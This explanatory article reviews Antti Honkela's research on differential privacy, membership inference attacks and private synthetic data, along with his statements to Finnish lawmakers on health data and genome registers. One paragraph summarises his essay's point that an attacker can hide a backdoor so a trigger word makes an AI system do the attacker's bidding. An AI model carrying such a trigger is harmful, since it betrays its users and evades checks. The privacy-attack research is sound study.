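| Patch Camelyon (tissue samples) | 2 | 256 / 65,536 | 3.2% / 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 8 / 2,048 | 46.0% / 1.3% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 8 / 512 | 40.8% / 3.7% |
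| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 37 | 8 / 32 | 16.0% / 15.0% |
| Resisc45 (aerial images) | 45 | 32 / 256 | 26.7% / 7.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 100 | 16 / 128 | 32.4% / 11.4% |

The attacker's advantage, TPR − FPR, falls roughly in proportion to 1/√S, where S is now the number of examples per class. Tobaben and colleagues derived this from a simple classifier that averages the examples in each class and compares new images with the averages. One example shifts its class average by an amount proportional to 1/S, while the random choice of the other examples shifts it by an amount proportional to 1/√S. The effect of one example relative to this random variation therefore shrinks as 1/√S, so halving the attacker's advantage takes four times as many examples per class.

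The real models came close to the theoretical exponent of −0.5. The fitted exponent was −0.51 at 10% false positives and −0.63 at 0.1%. A formula fitted to the Vision Transformer also predicted the results for the ResNet well. More classes made the models somewhat more vulnerable, which the theory did not predict.

These are averages, and some records are much more exposed. With 65,536 tissue images per class and 10% false positives, the attack identified 10.5% of members on average, hardly better than guessing. For the most vulnerable image, the rate was 49%. This maximum fell more slowly as the data grew, with an exponent of −0.27, so halving the advantage would take about 13 times as much data.

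The researchers then calculated how much data would reduce the attack's success to the limit that differential privacy guarantees. With two classes and 0.1% false positives, protecting the average record takes about 19,000 examples per class for ε = 1 and 320,000 for ε = 0.25. Protecting the most vulnerable record takes 7 million and 5.5 billion, respectively, even at 10% false positives. These last two figures are only rough indications, since they extrapolate at least a hundredfold beyond the largest experiment. The comparison also favours ordinary training, because a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 would leak far less than the limit allows.

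The formula works less well for models trained from scratch. For one such model, trained by Carlini and colleagues with 2,500 images per class, it predicts that the attack finds about 1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attack actually found 8.4%, though part of the gap may come from a stronger version of the attack. An attacker who knows some of the other training records might do better than the 1/√S law predicts. All the experiments used images, so they provide little evidence about language models.

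In FCAI's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?*, Honkela concluded that developers "need to use privacy-enhancing technologies such as differential privacy". The worst-case results support this for sensitive data. Tobaben and colleagues point out that differential privacy often barely reduces accuracy when developers have tens of thousands of examples per class and a good pretrained model.

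### Accuracy and smaller groups

With less data, private training can reduce accuracy considerably. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains, and the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

The group's main approach is to fine-tune a model that has already learned general features from public data. Training 1% of the parameters instead of all of them cuts the length of the noise vector to a tenth. Honkela told the University of Helsinki that private methods are already accurate enough in many applications. That is plausible for tasks that resemble the public data. But the privacy guarantee protects only the people in the fine-tuning data, not those in the public data.

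Smaller groups also tend to lose more accuracy. Once a model fits the majority well, the gradients of the majority's records become short, while those of rare or easily confused records stay long. DP-SGD clips the long gradients to the limit C, which reduces their influence on training. The people whose records are easiest to detect may therefore also get the worst predictions.

In *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem by estimating an average. In their example, 60% of the data points are near 0 and 40% are near 1, so the true average is 0.4. Without noise, and with a fixed C below 0.6, the estimate settles at two-thirds of C, where the clipped gradients from the two groups balance. Adaptive clipping, which other researchers had proposed partly to help minorities, makes this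 worse. In this example it adjusts C until half of the gradients are longer than C. Only the minority's gradients, 40% of the total, are ever longer than C, so the algorithm keeps lowering C and the estimate falls to 0, where it would be without the minority's data.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to set a minimum for C. On two image datasets, Fashion MNIST and a version of MNIST with few examples of the digit 8, this raised accuracy on the worst-predicted class by more than 10 percentage points compared with ordinary adaptive clipping, and by 5 points compared with a well-tuned constant C. Adapting C uses some of the privacy budget because it requires a count of the long gradients, but so much noise is added to the count that compensating for it takes only 0.5% more gradient noise. The gains were less consistent at very low ε. All the comparisons are with other private methods, so they show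 that the harm can be reduced but not that it disappears.

### Tuning

The minimum for C is one more setting to choose, and private training already has several. To save computation, many researchers tune only the learning rate and keep C and the batch size fixed. In *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025), Rehn, Zhao and colleagues found that no single choice works well across tasks.

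Theory had suggested a smaller C for stronger privacy, because the noise is proportional to C. In many of their experiments the opposite was true. Their formula for the C that minimises the error in a single step helps to explain why. In the simplest case, k clipped gradients all point the same way and have average length g. The best C is then

C = g × k² / (k² + σ²d),

where σ is the noise level and d the number of trained parameters. More noise lowers C if g stays the same. But noise also makes the model learn less, so its gradients stay long, especially for difficult classes, and a larger g raises C. Weaker pretrained models and harder datasets have the same effect. A small C in these cases mostly discards what the model could have learned from the difficult classes.

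A fixed amount of computing allows only so many passes through the data, so the batch size determines the number of training steps. Eight passes over 50,000 images give about 195 steps with batches of 2,048, but only eight if every batch contains the whole dataset. Earlier guides recommended large batches, which reduce the noise in each step. Rehn and colleagues looked at the total noise, σ√T over T steps. Under strong privacy, this hardly changes across a wide range of batch sizes, so smaller batches allow more steps with almost no increase in that noise. On CIFAR-100, good accuracy needed at least about 20 steps.

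They advise tuning C, the batch size and the learning rate together for each task. This improves accuracy but requires more computation, and each trial on private data can leak a little more information. When Zhao and colleagues accounted for this leakage in further tests, their method still matched or beat the alternatives, except when there were very few trials. Honkela and Kaski told CSC that they want to build an AI assistant that learns from many training runs and helps less experienced users choose settings without excessive computation.

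### Computing time

Ordinary training computes one gradient for a whole batch, but DP-SGD needs a separate one for each record. Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024), including a co-author from NVIDIA, measured how much extra computation this takes in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*. According to FCAI's *Faster AI systems that are also privacy-preserving*, the paper won the best paper award at the IEEE's conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning in March 2026. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

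With Opacus, the most widely used software for private training, Vision Transformers processed images 2.6 to 3.2 times more slowly than in ordinary training, and ResNets 4 to 8 times more slowly. Most of the extra time went into computing gradients separately for each image. In one profile, the gradient computation took 681 milliseconds instead of 164. Private training also needed more memory, so a graphics processor that could handle 268 images at once in ordinary training could handle only 35.

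A technique called ghost clipping avoids storing the separate gradients. In a simple layer, a record's gradient is a table of products between its list of inputs and its list of error signals. The table's length is the product of the two lists' lengths, so the computer can calculate it without building the table. It then gives records with long gradients less weight and computes one gradient for the whole batch. This roughly halved the extra computation and made room for 257 images.

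Some faster programs had gained speed by weakening the privacy guarantee. Privacy accounting usually assumes that each record enters a batch independently with a fixed probability, so batches vary in size. Many programs instead shuffle the data and split it into equal batches, but still report the ε for independent sampling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) cites an analysis of a single pass through the data, which found that shuffling leaked significantly more than independent sampling when the noise was low.

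Varying batch sizes are particularly awkward in JAX, a framework that compiles a program for fixed sizes and must recompile it when they change. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues always process full batches, then set the gradients of the surplus records to zero. Their version ran only about 1.2 times slower than ordinary training in PyTorch, another framework, though some of its speed probably comes from JAX itself.

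They also tested Opacus on up to 80 graphics processors. At 80, private training reached 69% of the ideal speed-up and ordinary training reached 53%, partly because private training is slower and puts less load on the network between machines. The experiments measured speed over four training steps, not the accuracy of finished models. Sebastian Rodriguez, the first author, told FCAI that the method can be twice as fast as standard libraries such as Opacus, and that large language models are the next step.

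### Synthetic data

Instead of training a model for one purpose, a hospital could release synthetic data, artificial records drawn from a model fitted to its real ones. These may not be safe, because this model can memorise real records too. With differential privacy, the hospital adds noise when it fits the model. It can then draw as many artificial records as it likes without weakening the privacy guarantee.

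Problems arise when researchers analyse these records as if they were real. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients, about half of them with a certain diagnosis, and a researcher wants to estimate how common it is in the wider population. Chance variation in who became a patient gives the number of diagnosed patients a standard deviation of 22.4. The hospital adds privacy noise with a standard deviation of 20, then draws 2,000 synthetic patients, which introduces a further error with a standard deviation of 22.4. The variances add, so the total error has a standard deviation of √(500 + 400 + 500) = 37.4.

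The usual formula includes only one of the three errors and gives 22.4, so the researcher's 95% interval will contain the true value only about 76% of the time. More synthetic patients make this worse. With 200,000, the interval is one-tenth as wide, but the first two errors remain, so it contains the true value about 12% of the time.

*Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Räisä, Jälkö, Kaski and Honkela, 2022), presented at AISTATS in 2023, describes a solution. The data holder first counts how many people have each combination of certain characteristics, such as education and income, and adds Gaussian noise to the counts. It then fits a model that reproduces the counts while assuming as little else as possible. The fitting is Bayesian and "noise-aware", meaning that the variance it assigns to each noisy count is the sampling variance plus the known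 variance of the privacy noise. This gives a posterior distribution over the model's parameters that is wider when there is more noise.

The data holder draws several sets of parameters from this posterior and generates one synthetic dataset from each. The researcher runs the same analysis on all of them and combines the results with Rubin's rules, which statisticians first developed for missing data. The combined estimate is the average of the individual ones. Its variance is

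(1 + 1/m) × b − v,

where m is the number of datasets, b the variance between their estimates and v the average variance that the usual formula gives within each.

In the hospital example, with many datasets, b is 1,400 and v is 500. Their difference, 900, is exactly the sum of the first two errors, because averaging removes the error from drawing synthetic patients. The interval is now about 59 patients either side of the estimate. With the real records it would have been 44, and the extra width comes from protecting privacy.

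Räisä and colleagues first tested the method on 2,000 simulated records with three yes-or-no variables, repeating the test 100 times. Four existing methods gave intervals that were too narrow even at ε = 100, which offers practically no privacy. A fifth, PrivLCM, gave valid intervals, but they were much wider than necessary. The new method's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. At strong privacy levels, it needed both noise-aware fitting and multiple datasets to achieve this.

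The larger test used ten characteristics of 46,043 people from the Adult dataset, which comes from the US census, to study what predicts a high income. PrivLCM could not handle data of this size. Of the methods that could, only the new one gave consistently reliable intervals, and at ε = 1 they were not much wider than those from the real data. However, the new method took up to ten hours, compared with 15 seconds for a standard method.

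The method also works only with categorical data, and the data holder has to choose the right counts. The intervals can be wrong if a researcher studies a relationship that the counts do not capture. Small groups are a problem here too, because the same amount of noise distorts a small count more than a large one. Some of the synthetic datasets contained no high earners from certain racial groups, which made the intervals for those groups extremely wide until the researchers adjusted the analysis.

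In the University of Helsinki's *Synthetic data can protect privacy*, Honkela recommends synthetic data for teaching, software development and preliminary analyses, but warns that "part of the information in the original data is always lost". When a result is too imprecise, he advises repeating the analysis on the real data if possible.

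## What he has told lawmakers and the public

Honkela regards privacy as a fundamental right. In a 2019 University of Helsinki interview, *Everyone has their secrets*, he cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and said that society can only function if people can keep secrets. He thinks anyone who claims to have nothing to hide "hasn't thought it through". Such a person might not want a health insurer to have their genome, or a prospective employer to read their private messages. He also makes a practical argument, which he repeats in his advice to lawmakers, that people hand over their data or install an app only if they trust whoever is behind it.

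He was less sure what to do about discrimination. Amazon had used a recruitment system that turned out to discriminate against women, and Honkela speculated that this may have been because the company had hired more men in the past. He said that researchers had not yet agreed, even in theory, on how to build non-discrimination into machine learning.

In February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he wrote about the abuse of AI systems in the University of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence knows you*. Language models can reproduce details that appeared in a single training document. Nobody can check a training set the size of the internet for confidential material, and filters on the output are never perfect. A few stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier mistake it for a speed limit sign. An attacker who supplies part of a system can also hide a back door in it,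 so that a certain word or pattern makes the system do what the attacker wants.

Honkela recommended differential privacy against memorisation, but he had no equally solid defence against manipulated inputs, where he saw the threat of an arms race between attack and defence. Safer systems also take more work and are often less accurate. He wanted customers to demand them anyway, but users often have little choice, and a badly protected system can also harm people who don't use it. He therefore compared data protection rules to the rules on electrical and fire safety. The comparison fits these outsiders well, since people can lose their home to a neighbour's faulty wiring that they had no way to inspect. It is weaker for official inspection, because an inspector can test the wiring of a finished building, whereas Honkela writes that a back door in a finished model is often impossible to detect.

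People may also want to withdraw their data after a model has been trained on it. A hospital can delete a patient's row from a database but not from a trained model, because every record has shifted the same parameters. The sure way to remove someone is to train the model again without them. In a January 2026 interview for the LUMI AI Factory, a support centre for AI developers, Honkela discussed "machine unlearning", the search for a method that takes less computation. According to the interviewer's summary, *Data Protection Day*, machine unlearning remains largely theoretical unless developers use special training methods. Differential privacy eases the problem by limiting how much a model depends on any one person, which leaves little to remove. Tools such as OpenDP are making it more accessible, but "implementing differential privacy securely is hard", Honkela said. Some training programs,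 for example, gained speed by weakening the privacy guarantee.

This matters legally because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover anonymous data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained in Opinion 28/2024 when a trained model counts as anonymous. Authorities have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data qualifies. The chances of extracting personal data about people in the training set and of obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, must both be insignificant. Authorities should consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

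Tests against membership inference and other attacks count as evidence, so the experiments of Honkela's group have some legal relevance. A model that withstands current attacks may still fail against a better one, whereas a differential privacy guarantee also covers future attacks. The Board did not specify what ε would be low enough.

Honkela was also one of 19 researchers who sent written statements to the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future when it considered the EU's proposed AI Act, according to the committee's opinion, *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 9/2021 vp* (2021). His interviews, his essay and his statements on Finnish bills deal with privacy, security and discrimination rather than catastrophic risks from AI.

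### Two bills in 2020

In June 2020 the Finnish government proposed changing the law to allow a contact-tracing app for covid-19. Phones would send each other random codes, and the app would warn people who had been near someone with a confirmed infection. Parliament's Social Affairs and Health Committee asked Honkela for his opinion, and he supported the bill in *Lausunto Hallituksen esityksestä eduskunnalle laiksi tartuntatautilain väliaikaisesta muuttamisesta* (2020). The app was decentralised and voluntary, and it collected no location data. The authorities could not order anyone into quarantine merely because the app had detected an exposure.

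His main objection was that some crucial protections appeared only in the explanatory text, which was also inconsistent. According to one passage, the codes would change often enough, but according to another they merely could change, for example after a certain time. If a phone kept sending the same code, anyone with receivers in several places could track its owner. Honkela wanted the law itself to require changing codes. He also wanted it to let only people with a confirmed infection report one, to prevent malicious false alarms. And he wanted the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare (THL) to publish the app's source code before the launch. He considered an official security review a good start, but thought a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret.

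He also suggested collecting anonymous statistics on how many contacts people had, which would be useful even if few people installed the app. If 40% of the population has the app and people mix at random, it detects only 16% of contacts, because both people need it. Most chains of infection then go untraced, but 16% is enough to estimate whether contacts are increasing. Finland launched the app, Koronavilkku, at the end of August 2020, and THL published its source code.

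That December, the committee consulted him on a bill about patient and social care records. A data breach at Vastaamo, a psychotherapy provider, had just become public, and some people were suggesting that such systems should hold only anonymised or pseudonymised records. In *Lausunto Hallituksen esityksestä eduskunnalle laiksi sosiaali- ja terveydenhuollon asiakastietojen sähköisestä käsittelystä* (2020), Honkela agreed with the government that this would not work, because altered records would be less useful for treatment and could endanger patients. No usable software existed for altering the records, and doing so by hand would overburden staff. Care records therefore need other protection, mainly limits on who can open them.

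He was more worried about wellbeing apps, which would be able to receive patient records with the user's consent. An app might offer some real or apparent benefit while its true purpose was to collect the records. Honkela proposed a secure environment in which apps could process records and take out only the results. He wanted lighter rules for apps that read only data they have written themselves, such as a simple blood sugar diary. The bill required certification for all wellbeing apps, which open-source projects could hardly afford.

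By contrast, developers of useful apps struggled to find training data. Finland's Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data, in force since May 2019, governs the use of such data for purposes other than care, and Findata grants permits under it. Honkela pointed out that Findata could release only aggregate statistics, such as averages, for product development, and that these are rarely useful for training a model. He argued that the GDPR is less strict because it doesn't cover reliably anonymised data. Finland could therefore allow developers to train models on anonymised synthetic data, or through a programming interface protected by differential privacy.

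Five years later, lawmakers had opened neither route. When the government revised the secondary-use law, some organisations asked it to add AI training to the permitted purposes. The government declined in its bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi sosiaali- ja terveystietojen toissijaisesta käytöstä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2025), because it would have to revise the list of purposes anyway for the European Health Data Space (EHDS). This EU regulation will let permit holders train algorithms on individual-level data, but its rules on secondary use apply only from 2029.

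### A register of everyone's genome

Honkela objected most firmly in November 2021, when the government was consulting on a law to set up a Genome Centre. Honkela (2021) argued in *Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi laiksi Genomikeskuksesta* that only running a national genome register could justify a new authority. The draft did not include such a register, and he opposed creating one. He also thought it irresponsible to create an expensive new authority while Findata was badly underfunded. By then he was deputy director of DataLit, a research project on the responsible use of health and social data, and a permanent expert on the health ministry's steering group for secondary use.

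A genome identifies its owner, and often a small part of it is enough. It also reveals information about close relatives, even future children. Anyone can already have the DNA in a stranger's hair sequenced for at most €1,000, but they have to find the stranger first. A national register would make it possible to identify practically any citizen from a hair. Unlike a stolen password, a leaked genome cannot be changed. Since no register is perfectly secure, Honkela concluded that the only way to rule out a leak was not to collect the data.

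He expected technology to make the register pointless fairly soon in any case. Data analysis was moving towards keeping data close to the people they describe, and homomorphic encryption allows computers to analyse data without decrypting them. He thought it would probably be feasible within ten years at the latest to build a system in which citizens control their own genomes and researchers use them with consent. The basic technology existed, but making it work on a large scale still required applied research and product development.

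That forecast runs until late 2031 and concerns what is feasible, which is a lower standard than a working national system. Besides encryption, the system would need something like differential privacy, because encryption hides the genomes during the computation but does not limit what the published results reveal.

The reliance on consent is a bigger difficulty. A year earlier, in his December 2020 statement, Honkela had said that research needed to use health data without asking each person, because the results would otherwise be distorted. People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. He did not mention this problem when he proposed consent for genomes.

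### Who should control access to health data

Under the 2019 law, a researcher who needs data from several bodies, such as a hospital and the social insurance institution Kela, applies to Findata. If Findata approves, it collects the data, links each person's records, replaces the identities with codes and delivers the result to a secure computing environment.

Universities complained that this hampered research. UNIFI, the council of university rectors, gathered problems from universities, hospital districts and other research bodies in *Tutkimuslainsäädännön akuutit ongelmakohdat*, which describes Findata as a major bottleneck. Combining registers requires knowing how each one records things. Researchers usually know this, but Findata cannot know it for every register. The Helsinki region's hospital districts, whose data stores were already technically connected, could have combined their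 data quickly and cheaply. Instead, they had to send the data to Findata and get them back, and every unnecessary transfer is a security risk. The requirements for secure environments also kept Finnish groups out of international projects.

The government responded with a distributed model. Applicants could still go to Findata or apply to each body separately. Other authorities, including THL, Kela and the wellbeing services counties (which run public health care), could compile and link the data. The government expected this to make research faster and cheaper.

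In *Lausunto*, a statement he signed as a professor and for DataLit, Honkela (2025) doubted the savings because someone would have to pay for running duplicate systems. He wrote that citizens who did not want researchers to use their data would have to tell many bodies instead of one and find it harder to learn who had received the data. Nobody would have clear responsibility for checking that a project got no more data than it needed. As a compromise, he suggested limiting the new route to the same kind of data from several bodies, such as the counties. That would have met much of the counties' need to combine each other's data. He accepted another of the universities' demands more readily, calling special permits for secure environments abroad a good compromise.

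He singled out two proposals as especially dangerous. The first would let the applicant choose who compiled the data if the bodies could not agree, even if the chosen body lacked the skills. The second would let several bodies share pseudonymisation keys. Anyone with a dataset and its key can restore the names, so if five bodies hold copies of the key, an intruder only has to break into the least secure one. Honkela thought this went against at least the spirit of the GDPR.

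The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health counted 99 responses in its summary of the consultation, *Lausuntotiivistelmä* (2025). Slightly under half supported the distributed model, including most of the universities and counties that replied. About a quarter saw both benefits and risks. The opponents included Findata, the parliamentary ombudsman and DataLit. Findata reported that, on average, three quarters of an application's processing time is spent waiting for information from applicants or data holders. Findata has an interest in the outcome, but if its figure is right, moving the decision elsewhere will not remove most of the delay.

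The table compares Honkela's requests with the government's bill and with the Social Affairs and Health Committee's report on it, *Valiokunnan mietintö StVM 15/2025 vp* (2025).

| Honkela's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Findata compiles the data if the bodies disagree | Accepted in the bill |
| Only Findata links data from different kinds of register | Rejected, but the committee made resources and expertise the basis for choosing who does it |
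| Bodies do not share pseudonymisation keys | Not accepted in full: bodies that process their own data separately may use a key created by Findata |
| One central place to object to the use of one's data | Postponed to the EHDS legislation; the committee wants it assessed |
| Findata approves every release of anonymised data outside secure environments | Findata decides if the data come from several bodies, but a single body can release its own |
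| The steering group includes a university representative | The bill removes the group from the law |

Honkela's one clear success was on having Findata step in when bodies disagree. At least nine other respondents, including Kela and the University of Helsinki, had also asked for this, and the committee did not list him among the experts it consulted. Several bodies may still end up with the same key, although the law requires different codes for each research project, which limits what a leaked key can expose. His doubts about costs gained some support. The government had first planned no extra funding, but the ministry then told the committee that the counties would need new staff and skills, and the 2026 budget proposal set aside €1 million for them. The government planned for most changes to the secondary-use law to take effect in May 2026.

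Honkela's 2021 call for decentralised storage of genome data is mostly compatible with his 2025 defence of a central authority, because the first concerned where data are stored and the second who may access them. Data can stay in many places while one authority decides on access, links what a project needs and keeps the key. A genome register would hold everyone's data permanently, whereas Findata compiles data for individual projects. In both cases Honkela wanted fewer places where a single failure could expose people, and an easier way for citizens to refuse.

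Findata still gathers identifiable data from many sources, and his argument that no register is perfectly secure applies to it as well. His group's 2017 method for distributed data does not solve this problem, because it adds up contributions from different people. Register research often has to link the same person's hospital and benefit records, and someone has to be trusted to do that.
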